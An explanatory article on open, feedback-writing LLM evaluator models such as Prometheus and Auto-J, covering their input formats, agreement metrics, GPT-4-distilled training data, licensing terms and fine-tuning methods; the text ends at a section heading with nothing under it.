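# Open evaluator models that write feedback before a verdict

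## What a feedback-writing evaluator model is

An evaluator model is a language model that has been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to judge what other language models write. A feedback-writing evaluator first writes an assessment, called feedback, and then gives a verdict, which is either a score for one response or a choice between two. The best-known early examples are Prometheus and Auto-J, both from October 2023. Both are open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Both learned to judge from feedback written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. This method is called distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher.

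Such models are needed because older automatic metrics handle free text badly. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a response shares with a reference text. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which two models are told that a band has released two albums and asked how many it would have released with two more. One model correctly answers "4". The other produces only the fragment "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The reference text is a full sentence containing the band's name, so the fragment gets higher ROUGE and BLEU scores than the correct answer, which gets zero. The judgment in the JudgeLM data gives the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1, with a few sentences of explanation. People can judge such cases too, but they are slow and expensive, and a team training a model may want thousands of judgments a day.

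### What goes in and what comes out

A user of Prometheus fills in a text template with the instruction given to the judged model, the model's response, a rubric and a reference answer. The rubric states a criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The reference answer is an example response that deserves a 5. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), which still used Prometheus more than two years after its release, prints the template's wording. Under these instructions, Prometheus must write detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, then an integer score from 1 to 5. A fixed marker separates the two so that code can extract the score. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the marker also helps keep the output from degenerating.

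When Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) asked general open models of the time for judgments in *Prometheus 2*, the outputs often broke the required format, and the researchers had to repeat the query until they got a readable score.

A reward model does a related job, but it takes an instruction and a response and returns only a single number. Its makers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have ranked, so that the preferred response gets the higher number, and whatever those people valued becomes fixed in the model. A user can't ask an ordinary reward model whether a reply is formal enough to send to the boss, which is one of the rubrics the Prometheus paper mentions, but Prometheus takes that question as part of its input. Feedback-writing evaluators also give their verdicts as ordinary text. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out that its evaluator generates "1",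 "2" or "Tie" the way it generates any other word, so it needs no separate classification head, the extra output layer that turns a language model into a classifier.

The other familiar method is to send nearly the same template to a large proprietary model such as GPT-4. The input and output can be identical to those of Prometheus, and in 2023 the proprietary model's verdicts were usually better. The difference is who holds the model, and most of the argument for open evaluators is based on that.

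Some similar models write only feedback or give only a verdict. Shepherd (Wang, Yu and colleagues, *Shepherd*, 2023) critiques a response without giving a score or choice. The "decision models" of 2026, which Subramanian (2026) tested as judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, return probabilities for a yes/no question, a choice or a score, and write no text. PandaLM and JudgeLM produce both parts, but give the verdict before the reasons. A language model generates text from left to right, with each word depending on the words before it, so feedback can influence a verdict only if it comes first. Zhu and colleagues put JudgeLM's scores first so that users who need only the scores can skip the slow step of generating the reasons.

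### The two formats in symbols

The Prometheus 2 paper sets out both formats as functions. Write *i* for the instruction, *r* for a response, *a* for the reference answer, *e* for the rubric, *v* for the feedback and *s* for the verdict. Absolute scoring, which other papers call direct assessment or pointwise grading, is

(*i*, *r*, *a*, *e*) → (*v*, *s*), where *s* is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

Pairwise comparison takes a second response:

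(*i*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *a*, *e*) → (*v*, *s*), where *s* is A if *r*₁ is better and B if *r*₂ is better.

The symbols *e* and *v* mean different things in the two formats. In absolute scoring, the rubric *e* includes a description of each of the five scores, while in pairwise comparison it is only the criterion. The pairwise feedback *v* describes what the two responses have in common and how they differ on that criterion. This version of pairwise comparison also doesn't allow ties, which PandaLM and Auto-J both do.

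Not every evaluator uses every input. Auto-J, introduced in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun et al., 2023), receives neither a rubric nor a reference answer, because its criteria were used only to guide the feedback that GPT-4 wrote for training. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) gives a looser definition that covers these variants. The input is a protocol (the task and the rubric), a question and a set of responses, and the output is a judgment and a critique, which may be empty. This definition also covers jobs such as finding the faulty step in a proof or checking an answer against a known solution. Since the same evaluator can explain its verdict on one call and return only the verdict on the next, writing feedback can be a setting as well as a type of model.

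An example in the Prometheus 2 paper shows why the formula includes the rubric. The instruction is to explain what "containerization" means in software development, why it matters, and what role the program Docker plays in it. Response A compares it to putting items in a box, where the software and its components go into a container and Docker helps to pack them. Response B describes packaging an application with its configuration files, libraries and dependencies into a standalone unit. Kim and colleagues note that both responses are decent if the criterion is plain helpfulness.

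Suppose the criterion is whether the response uses simple language that a beginner can follow. The feedback on A praises the box analogy as particularly helpful but takes off a point because A hardly explains why containers matter. When the criterion is instead accurate use of industry terms and jargon, and the evaluator compares A with B, the feedback criticizes the same analogy as imprecise, though easy to understand. It credits B for using words like "dependencies", and the verdict is B. The figure does not compare A with B on the beginner's criterion, but it shows that the same analogy can count for or against a response depending on the criterion the user supplies.

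The evaluator deducted a point for missing content, although the rubric asked about simple language. The deduction can be defended, since a beginner may need to hear why the topic matters, or criticized because the feedback strayed from its criterion. A score without feedback would not have shown the reason for the deduction, so readers could not have debated it.

### Two ways of counting agreement

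Researchers judge an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with those of people or of a stronger model such as GPT-4. For scores they mostly report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 (one list falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise together in exact proportion). For scores *x* and *y* with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*,

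Pearson = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

The agreement rate, a simpler measure, is the share of cases in which the evaluator's verdict equals the reference verdict. The two measures can give completely different results, as four invented responses show.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Pearson with the person | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
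| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Evaluator P | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Evaluator Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 75% |

Evaluator P scores every response one point higher than the person does, so it never matches the person's score, yet its correlation is perfect. Evaluator Q matches the person on three of the four responses but gives the best one the lowest score. The numerator of Q's correlation is 0.5 and the denominator is √(5 × 2.75), or about 3.71, which gives 0.13. P would work well for ranking responses but badly for a rule such as "accept anything that scores 4".

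The usual measure for pairwise comparison is the agreement rate. If a person prefers A, B, B and A in four pairs and the evaluator picks A, B, A and A, the rate is 75%. Tossing a coin would give 50% on average, so a rate of 60% is only 10 points better than chance. Some papers count a pair as agreement only if the evaluator picks the correct response in both orders of presentation, which lowers the chance rate to 25%.

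### From PandaLM to the evaluators of 2026

PandaLM came first, in June 2023, as a tool for choosing among training settings, and its teacher was GPT-3.5. Shepherd followed in August, trained on critiques from Stack Exchange, Reddit and paid annotators instead of a teacher model's. Auto-J, which handles single responses and pairs in one model, came out in October, followed by Prometheus, which added the user's own rubric. JudgeLM appeared late that month, in sizes from 7 to 33 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Prometheus 2 in 2024 covered both single responses and pairs by merging the parameters of two evaluators, each trained on one format. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) presents a small open evaluator for scoring, classification and comparison, and *BoRP* (2026) used M-Prometheus, a 14-billion-parameter descendant of Prometheus built on the Qwen2.5 model, as its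 specialised judge. Some recent evaluators are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching the right verdict. FARE, which Xu and colleagues at Salesforce released in October 2025, also does without a teacher. The model writes several judgments of each case, and its makers train it on one that reached the correct verdict.

### The case for open evaluators, then and now

Kim and colleagues gave three reasons in 2023 for not relying on GPT-4 as the judge. Its workings were closed, which made fair evaluation depend on a company. Its versions changed outside the user's control, so results might not repeat, and it was expensive. The PandaLM and JudgeLM papers also cited privacy, because a judge behind an API (a provider's paid online interface) receives all the text it judges.

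The privacy argument still holds, and so does the complaint about closed models. But both are reasons to use open weights in general. They favoured specialised evaluators only in 2023, when Kim and colleagues found that even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, could not judge well by a custom rubric. General open models have since become good judges. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B beats the specialised FARE-20B on four of five pairwise benchmarks, while FARE-20B beats gpt-oss-20B, a general model of its own size, on all five. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge how software agents call their tools, and gpt-oss-120B came closest to the human annotators. On this evidence, specialised training still improves accuracy at a given size, but a user who can run a much larger general model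 may not need it.

Users now get more warning of version changes than they did. OpenAI, for example, promises to email customers before it retires a model they use. Some model names still refer to models that change, however. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest", which follows whatever ChatGPT runs, while recommending other models for production work. Retirement is a harder problem. Killed by OpenAI, a hobbyist's tracker, lists the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo (GPT-4-1106) as retired. That model wrote the pairwise feedback used to train Prometheus 2, which is still available for download.

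A frozen copy of an open evaluator gives repeatable verdicts, but its accuracy can fall when it judges answers from newer models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition-style mathematics problems, accuracy dropped in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case.

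Cost has changed most. The 2023 estimate was that scoring 16 models on 1,000 instructions with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000, or more than 12 cents a judgment. In October 2026 CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* listed GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens (word pieces) and 50 cents per million output tokens. If a judgment takes 2,000 tokens in and 300 out, the same 16,000 judgments cost $5.60. Luna is a cheap model and may not be the judge one wants, but a university group can afford stronger ones too. By Subramanian's figures, choosing among 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts costs about $83 with GPT-5.6 in its reasoning mode and $131 with Claude Opus 5.5.

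Expense is again a problem in reinforcement learning, where a training run may call its judge thousands of times per batch. Open evaluators that write feedback have the added handicap of being slow. *BoRP* says M-Prometheus was slower than another judge in its comparison because of the extra tokens its feedback takes up. A decision model avoids that expense. Given one reference answer per prompt from GPT-5.6, the decision model Jev did Subramanian's selection task for about $5 per 1,000 prompts, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

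## Building the training data from a stronger model's feedback

Prometheus and Auto-J both learned from GPT-4's feedback. For Prometheus, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 generate almost all of the training data, including the responses, and set each score before GPT-4 wrote the response and feedback. Li and colleagues built Auto-J's data from real questions and answers, most of which people had already compared, and kept GPT-4's comparisons only where they matched the human choice.

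### The Feedback Collection

The Feedback Collection, the training set for Prometheus, began with 50 rubrics that the researchers wrote. They then showed GPT-4 four of these at random and asked it to brainstorm a new one. They also had it paraphrase the new rubrics, so that Prometheus would recognise the same criterion when it was worded differently. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics.

GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, 20,000 in all, and a reference answer for each instruction. Each instruction had to require the quality named in the rubric without revealing the rubric. The prompt described the reference answer as one that would score 5 and would resemble what GPT-4 normally writes when prompted well, so the top score is based on GPT-4's own way of writing.

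The researchers then used GPT-4 to generate the responses that Prometheus would learn to judge. For every instruction, they prompted it once for each score from 1 to 5, giving it the instruction, the rubric, the reference answer and the score. GPT-4 had to write a response that would earn that score, followed by feedback explaining why. The response had to have as many sentences as the reference answer, and the feedback had to end with the overall score. This produced 100,000 responses with feedback, 20,000 at each score. Most responses are close to 200 tokens long, whatever their score.

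Kim and colleagues found this sequence by trial and error. When they asked GPT-4 for every component at once, it wrote very similar responses and feedback for different scores. They got better text at a lower cost by generating the instruction and reference answer first, then each response together with its feedback.

### What it means to fix the score first

A working evaluator goes from instruction, response, reference answer and rubric to feedback and score, or (*i*, *r*, *a*, *e*) → (*v*, *s*) in the notation used earlier. When GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Collection, it performed

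(*i*, *a*, *e*, *s*) → (*r*, *v*).

To create the training data, the stronger model is given a score and generates a response and feedback to match it. Prometheus is then trained with the response as input and the feedback and score as output. It therefore learns to imitate justifications of a score that was already fixed, but in use it has to write them without being given the score.

An equal number of examples at each score keeps the student from leaning towards the most common score, but real responses are hard to balance. For a comparison model, Kim and colleagues took 67,500 scored responses from FLASK, an existing collection of real models' answers. So many had a score of 5 that evening out the scores left only 30,000. Length also needs to be controlled, because language models tend to give longer answers higher scores when they judge, and a student could learn to do the same if the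 good answers in its training data were also the long ones. Because GPT-4 wrote each flawed response and its criticism together, the feedback should describe what is actually in the response.

GPT-4's feedback doesn't always describe the response accurately. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the instruction is to explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it, and the rubric measures whether a non-expert could follow the explanation. The response, which GPT-4 wrote to match a set score, is full of chemical formulas and words like "chloroplasts". GPT-4 rightly criticizes these in its feedback, but it opens by praising the explanation for using analogies that make it more relatable, and the response contains no analogies. The score is 3, and perhaps GPT-4 included praise because a 3 seems to call for some. Human annotators rated this feedback as equal to Prometheus's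 feedback on the same response, and the researchers describe both as good, so this kind of error is easy to miss.

A second worry is that a response written to earn a 3 may not deserve it. Kim and colleagues built their in-distribution test, Feedback Bench, by the same procedure and had GPT-4 score its responses without seeing the intended scores. GPT-4's scores correlated with the intended ones at 0.74. That is noticeably lower than the correlations between scores the same version of GPT-4 gave in separate runs on three sets of responses from real models, which ranged from 0.835 to 0.952.

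The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus reached 0.86 on Feedback Bench, matching the assigned scores more closely than GPT-4 did. Its developers point out that they trained it on this kind of data, and that the comparison disadvantages GPT-4 because it mixes scores given by judging an answer with scores assigned before the answer was written. Prometheus may have partly learned how GPT-4 writes when it aims for a 2 or a 4, which is of little use for judging answers that weren't written to earn a particular score.

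### The Preference Collection

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues turned the same material into pairwise comparisons. Each instruction already had five responses with different scores, which gives 10 pairs per instruction and 200,000 in total. The response with the higher assigned score wins, and it appears as response A in half of the pairs and as response B in the rest.

Of the ten pairs, four differ by one point, three by two, two by three and one by four. If the assigned scores are right, most of the comparisons are therefore fairly easy. Two good models' answers to the same question will often be closer in quality than most of these pairs.

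GPT-4-1106 wrote new feedback with the outcome already in its prompt. The researchers asked it to explain why, for example, response A is better. They told it to discuss what the responses share and how they differ, then state the outcome only at the end. The text therefore reads like deliberation, even though GPT-4 was given the outcome first. The prompt also included the reference answer, with instructions not to mention it and to write as if GPT-4 already knew its contents. As a result, the feedback can identify details missing from both responses without showing where those details came from.

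Five annotators with a background in language processing checked 200 examples. They found the feedback coherent with the verdict in 99.5% of cases and suited to the criterion in 98.5%. In 88% of cases, they preferred it to the two pieces of feedback from the Feedback Collection joined together. These high figures measure how well the feedback argues for a given verdict. The annotators did not have to decide which response was better, so they could have approved persuasive feedback that favored the wrong one.

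### Auto-J's data

Li and colleagues gathered their pairs from six public datasets. Most came from Chatbot Arena, where users ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. Each item had a query, two responses and a human label of first, second or tie. The researchers sorted the queries into 58 scenarios, such as planning, writing song lyrics and correcting code, and wrote 332 criteria by hand. The planning criteria include whether the steps are feasible and whether the plan covers matters like budget and logistics.

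A classifier did the sorting, with an accuracy of about 73% on its own test set, so GPT-4 must sometimes have judged a response by the criteria for a different kind of task. The prompt offered some protection against this by telling GPT-4 to use only criteria that clearly separated the two responses, ignore those that didn't suit the query, and add other factors of its own. For exam questions and other scenarios that need reasoning, GPT-4 first had to work out its own answer, according to Li and colleagues' notes to their released data.

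The researchers then discarded every comparison in which GPT-4's verdict contradicted the human label, along with any output they couldn't convert into a standard format. They kept at most 100 examples per scenario, which left 3,436 comparisons. Twenty-two scenarios reached that limit, while summarising notes has two examples and simplifying code has one.

Li and colleagues had no human scores to filter against for single responses. They also found that GPT-4 kept too closely to the criteria when these were in its prompt, so they made three calls for each of 960 responses. GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then merged the two and gave a rating from 1 to 10.

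In one of their examples, a user asked for a five-day trip plan for France and a model replied with a four-day plan. Without the criteria, GPT-4 wrote a short critique that noted the missing day and the long journey from Paris to the Riviera on day four. With them, it wrote a longer critique that also noted the missing day, as well as the lack of a timetable, a budget and less touristy attractions. The merged critique includes all of these points and ends with a rating of 5. The criteria for planning include a budget, but it is debatable whether the user wanted one, since the request was one line long.

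Both critiques list only shortcomings, as instructed, and the rating was based on a merged version of the two. Only 34 of the 960 ratings are 7 or higher. The responses came from 2023 models, so some of the low ratings may be fair, but the instruction to list only faults probably lowered them further. Auto-J seems to have learned to rate low too. When its developers used it to rate 53 open models on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions, every model's average fell between 4.29 and 5.69. Its ranking of the models was still almost the same as GPT-4's, with a correlation of 0.97, but a user who accepted only responses rated above 7 would accept very few.

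### Later recipes

In *CritiqueLLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2024) argued that simply prompting GPT-4 for judgments was a weak way to make training data. They found that evaluators trained on such judgments wrote uninformative critiques, especially without a reference answer, and so were poor at telling good responses from slightly worse ones. They instead collected one good kind of critique and rewrote it into the other kinds.

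In the *CritiqueLLM* procedure, GPT-4 first receives a substitute reference answer and writes a critique and score for a single response. It then converts these critiques in two ways. In one, it turns the single-response critiques into a comparison of two responses and then removes mentions of the reference answer. In the other, it does the same steps in the opposite order. Removing the mentions is meant to drop the direct comparison with the reference but keep the information that came from it. The student thus gets detailed critiques for all four settings (one response or two, with a reference or without). The drawback is similar to that of the Preference Collection, because a student that learns from critiques containing facts absent from its input may learn to assert such facts whether or not it knows them.

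Other teams used more than one teacher. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) presents MultiCritique, a pipeline that collects critiques from multiple models and filters them with a score based on revisions. In *Praetor*, Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) used two teachers to check each other and worked on a much larger scale, with about 947,000 examples in Chinese and English.

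For Praetor, the researchers took questions from public instruction datasets and had 12 models of differing ability answer them. GLM-4-Air, a proprietary Chinese model, wrote a set of criteria for each question. GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V2.5 then each wrote a critique and a verdict, and the researchers kept an example only if the two scores matched. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, removed critiques that didn't fit their own verdicts. The researchers picked one of the two critiques at random for the training set.

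Filtering raised average correlation with the reference scores from 0.70 to 0.76 and agreement on pairs from 62.8% to 65.7%, compared with training on the same amount of unfiltered data. The real gain may be smaller, because DeepSeek-V2.5 also helped label several of the test sets. Agreement between the teachers doesn't prove they are right, since two models can make the same mistake. Both teachers were also among the 12 models that wrote responses, so each sometimes judged its own work. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the data may carry biases from the models that made it, and say they have no good way of finding them.

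### Choosing a recipe

| Data | Examples | Responses from | Criteria | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Collection | 100,000 | GPT-4 | 1,000 rubrics, grown from 50 | A score assigned in advance |
| Preference Collection | 200,000 pairs | GPT-4 | The same 1,000, without score descriptions | The higher assigned score |
| Auto-J, pairs | 3,436 | Many models | 332, written by hand | GPT-4's choice, if it matches the human label |
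| Auto-J, single responses | 960 | Many models | The same 332 | GPT-4's rating after merging two critiques |
| Praetor | About 947,000 | 12 models | Written for each question | Two teachers giving the same score |

**Synthetic or real responses.** Synthetic responses let the builder control scores and lengths, and they can be produced for any rubric, but an evaluator trained on them can do worse on real responses. The correlation of the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus with GPT-4 fell from 0.86 on Feedback Bench to about 0.47 on each of three test sets with responses from real models. Kim and colleagues suggest that the instructions caused the drop, because those in the training data are long and detailed (a city planner wants new ideas for dealing with congestion and air pollution), while those in the tests are often a single short question. The instructions may be only part of the cause,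 because the responses and the way GPT-4 produced the reference scores also changed. For Feedback Bench, GPT-4 wrote responses to match assigned scores, while for the other tests it scored existing responses.

Auto-J offers a rough comparison because it and the larger Prometheus both started from the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that the correlation with human scores on FLASK was 0.473 for Auto-J and 0.449 for Prometheus. Auto-J was trained on 4,396 judgments, compared with 100,000 for Prometheus, and it works without a rubric or reference answer. Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4-1106's scores was higher than Auto-J's on one of two other test sets (0.492 to 0.351) and slightly lower on the other (0.404 to 0.432). The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of real responses, but these results give little reason to think that 100,000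 synthetic examples are worth much more than a few thousand real ones.

Kim and colleagues trained a comparison model on FLASK data, which had only 12 broad rubrics, such as factuality and readability. On Feedback Bench's unseen rubrics, its correlation was 0.454, barely above the untrained base model's 0.450. On held-out FLASK data, which used the same 12 rubrics, it beat Prometheus by 0.517 to 0.467. Someone who knows exactly which criteria the evaluator will apply may therefore do best to collect data for only those criteria. The experiment doesn't show that the number of rubrics made the difference, because the FLASK model was also trained on fewer examples and a different kind of response.

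Leng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by replacing the criteria for each question with one set for each type of task. Correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.73, and agreement on pairs fell from 65.7% to 63.4%. In their example of two tasks of the same type, factual correctness is essential to a question about the current state of AI but can be irrelevant to a request for a poem. The benefit of question-specific criteria is modest, and it has to be weighed against the drawback of having a model write them. The rubrics in the Feedback Collection reflect GPT-4's choices about what to grade. Kim and colleagues showed that these rubrics overlap little in wording, but some are paraphrases, so 1,000 rubrics may contain considerably fewer than 1,000 distinct ideas.

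**Filtering by human labels.** Auto-J's recipe is the only one of these that checks each of the teacher's verdicts against a human label and discards those that disagree. This removes GPT-4's mistakes wherever the human label is right, but it also removes hard cases, apparently including many ties. People called 27% of pairs a tie in Auto-J's test set, which comes largely from the same sources as the training data, compared with 7% in the filtered training data. The two sets have different mixes of scenarios, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 seldom declared a tie, so the filter discarded most of the pairs people found equal. The student then gets little practice in saying that two responses are equally good.

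An alternative would be to keep the disputed pairs, tell GPT-4 the human verdict and ask it to explain. That would keep the hard cases, but GPT-4 would be justifying a verdict it was given, as in the Preference Collection. Human labels also cover only the choice between responses, so a comparison can pass Auto-J's filter with the right verdict and a bad reason.

### What the teachers' terms allow

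Kim and colleagues released the Prometheus 2 models under the Apache 2.0 licence and say that the models can be used commercially. The Preference Collection, however, is subject to OpenAI's terms of use for generated data, and the researchers intend it for research. A company that wants to run Prometheus 2 is therefore in a clearer position than one that wants to train its own evaluator on the same feedback.

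OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models. Whether an evaluator competes with GPT-4 is debatable. An evaluator that grades a company's customer service replies hardly seems to compete, but one that supplies the rewards for training a rival chatbot comes much closer. Anyone with commercial plans should settle this before generating 100,000 pieces of feedback.

The base model's licence can also impose conditions. Li and colleagues distribute Auto-J under the Llama 2 licence and its smaller bilingual version under the Yi licence, following the licences of their base models. Changing teachers avoids only some of these problems. Praetor's critiques came from GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V2.5, which have their own terms, and some of its questions came from a dataset called Evol-Instruct-Chinese-GPT4. OpenAI's output may well have entered the training data through those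 questions, so a builder needs to record where every part of an example came from, including the parts the teacher didn't write.

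## Training the student model

The simplest way to train an evaluator is supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to copy its teacher's judgments. Prometheus and Auto-J were both trained this way. Many newer evaluators write their own feedback during training and are rewarded for reaching the right verdict.

### Copying the teacher's text

A training example is one long string of tokens. The input comes first: the instruction, the response and any rubric or reference answer. The output follows, with the feedback, then the verdict. At each position in the output, the student gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's actual token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. For an input *x* and output tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T,

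loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*.

Training adjusts the student's parameters to make this sum smaller. The sum leaves out the input, which the student reads but doesn't have to predict, and engineers call this masking. Kim and colleagues found that Prometheus judged poorly when they didn't mask the instruction, probably because the input is much longer than the output and includes thousands of answers that GPT-4 wrote to deserve a score of 1 or 2. Without masking, the student would spend much of its training learning to write bad answers.

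Prometheus writes the marker "[RESULT]" before the score. This gives the student a fixed point at which to end the prose and write a single digit. Kim and colleagues found that the output could degenerate without the marker, which in language models usually means repetition or nonsense.

The untrained Llama-2-Chat models wrote scores in inconsistent formats, such as "[SCORE 5]" or "Score: 4 out of 5". The researchers needed extra code to extract the scores, and the outputs were still hard to read automatically. A few worked examples in the prompt might have fixed the format, but inputs of up to 3,072 tokens left no room for them.

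An evaluator can also reach its output limit before it gives a verdict. Kim and colleagues capped Prometheus's output at 256 tokens, and feedback that exceeds such a cap is cut off before the score. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a language model trained with a verdict-writing judge, attributes 4.6 points of apparent quality to how the judge emitted its verdicts. It recommends checking how often a judge finishes and gives a readable verdict, and repeating the check at the length limit used in training.

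### The verdict's share of the loss

If the feedback has 150 tokens and the score has one, the score is one token in 151, or 0.7% of the output. This count leaves out the marker, which is always the same and soon adds almost nothing to the loss.

Its share of the loss can be a little higher, because harder tokens cost more. Take an invented but plausible average loss of 0.8 for each feedback token, and a student that has no idea of the score. It gives each of the five scores a probability of 0.2, which costs 1.61. The score's share of the loss is

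1.61 / (150 × 0.8 + 1.61) = 1.3%.

If the student goes from blind guessing to giving the right score a probability of 0.9, the total loss falls by 1.50. The loss falls by the same amount if the student gets very slightly better at imitating GPT-4's wording, making each feedback token 1% more probable (for example, raising its probability from 0.450 to 0.4545).

This calculation understates how much the student learns about judging, because the last token rarely decides the score. By then the feedback has already praised or criticized the response, and in the Feedback Collection it has usually stated the overall score. The student does most of its judging at a few points in the feedback, such as the words after "However, the response". But those words are also a small minority of the feedback, and most of the rest only make the text fluent.

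Giving the score token more weight probably wouldn't help much either. During training, the student predicts the score after reading GPT-4's feedback, which already reveals the score, but in use it relies on its own feedback. A student could learn to infer the score perfectly from GPT-4's feedback and still write the wrong feedback itself.

In early experiments on Auto-J, Li and colleagues put the criteria for each scenario in the student's input. The trained models did badly and often just paraphrased the criteria instead of judging by them. The researchers therefore left the criteria out of Auto-J's input, so the student had to learn from GPT-4's feedback what mattered in each scenario.

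### Settings and the starting model

Li and colleagues trained Auto-J briefly, starting from Llama-2-13B-chat and making five passes over the data, or epochs, with 675 parameter updates of 64 examples each. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to a peak of 0.00001 over the first 3% of training and then fell gradually to zero. Each epoch had nearly 8,800 examples, because the researchers added a copy of each pair with the responses swapped and duplicated the single-response examples to keep the balance. They used eight A100 GPUs. Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus with the same number of GPUs, learning rate and limit of 4,096 tokens per example.

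Kim and colleagues also trained four 7-billion-parameter models on the Feedback Collection to compare them as starting points. Llama-2 is the plain pretrained model, and Llama-2-Chat is the version that Meta tuned to follow instructions and human preferences. Vicuna is a Llama-2 model that other researchers tuned on chatbot conversations, and Code-Llama was trained further on code. The table gives each evaluator's correlation with GPT-4's scores.

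| Starting model (7B) | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 0.829 | 0.430 |
| Llama-2 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Code-Llama | 0.761 | 0.470 |

Kim and colleagues chose Llama-2-Chat, which did best on the in-distribution test. Code-Llama came last on that test but first on Vicuna Bench, which has 80 prompts and responses from real models. Seven of those prompts involve code, and the researchers found that Code-Llama gave more detailed feedback on them. Seven prompts are too few to show that this explains its lead, and the gap of 0.013 between the top two models could easily be chance.

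Model size made a bigger difference, though not on Feedback Bench, the in-distribution test. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised Prometheus's correlation on that benchmark's unseen rubrics only from 0.847 to 0.860. On MT Bench, which uses different prompts and responses from real models, the correlation rose from 0.293 to 0.473. A builder who looked only at Feedback Bench might have chosen the smaller model to save memory, without seeing how much worse it did on MT Bench.

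Builders can also start from a model trained to reason at length. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) built evaluators from ordinary Qwen2.5 models and from versions that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples of reasoning. The reasoning versions did better at all three sizes on RM-Bench, which depends heavily on mathematics and code, and worse at all three on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning version scored 83.9 on RM-Bench, against 79.1 for the ordinary one, and 69.8 on RMB, against 73.0. As with Code-Llama, the starting model's strengths carried over into judging.

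Imitating a larger model may help less when the student is already strong. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,000 justifications from Qwen3-235B. With rubrics from the same generator, Qwen3-8B averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks without this training and 87.0% with it. The gain for the 14-billion-parameter model was only 0.7 points.

### Keeping the judgments that turn out right

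A builder who already knows which response is better can have the student write its own judgments, then train it on those that reach the right verdict. This is called rejection sampling, and FARE's training also used it. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Llama-3-70B-Instruct without any human preference labels.

Training required pairs in which one response was clearly worse. Another model, Mixtral, answered each of 20,582 real user requests, then changed the request slightly and answered the new version. If the user had asked for a vegetarian lasagne recipe, the second answer might be a good recipe for vegetarian curry. It is well written but doesn't do what the user asked, so the first answer should be judged better.

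The evaluator, which was Mixtral in the first round, then wrote 15 judgments of each pair. Wang and colleagues discarded the judgments with the wrong verdict and picked one of the rest at random. If every verdict was wrong, they dropped the pair. They then fine-tuned the original Llama model on the chosen judgments, computing the loss only on the judgments, and used the fine-tuned model as the evaluator in the next round.

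Accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after the first round and 88.3% after the fifth. The first round is close to ordinary distillation with a filter, so the later gains suggest that a model can improve on a teacher's judgments by learning from its own. On MT-Bench, however, agreement with human votes rose only from 77.8% to 79.0% after the first round and ended at 78.9%. The later gains may therefore be specific to the kinds of pairs in RewardBench.

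In this recipe, the correct verdict for each pair is known from how the pair was made. The feedback is not checked directly and only has to lead to a correct verdict, which is a weak test when there are two possible answers. A model that guessed at random would get at least one of 15 verdicts right 99.997% of the time, so the filter would keep a judgment for nearly every pair, however poor the reasoning.

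*Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) compared a similar method directly with imitation. A model rated its own answers while seeing a reference answer, and the ratings were then adjusted for how close each answer was in meaning to the reference. A judge trained on these ratings learned to score answers without a reference. Surprisingly, its scores correlated better with GPT-4's than did those of judges distilled from GPT-4 itself or from GPT-3.5-turbo. This result concerns only the scores and doesn't show that the written feedback improved.

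### Learning from good and bad judgments together

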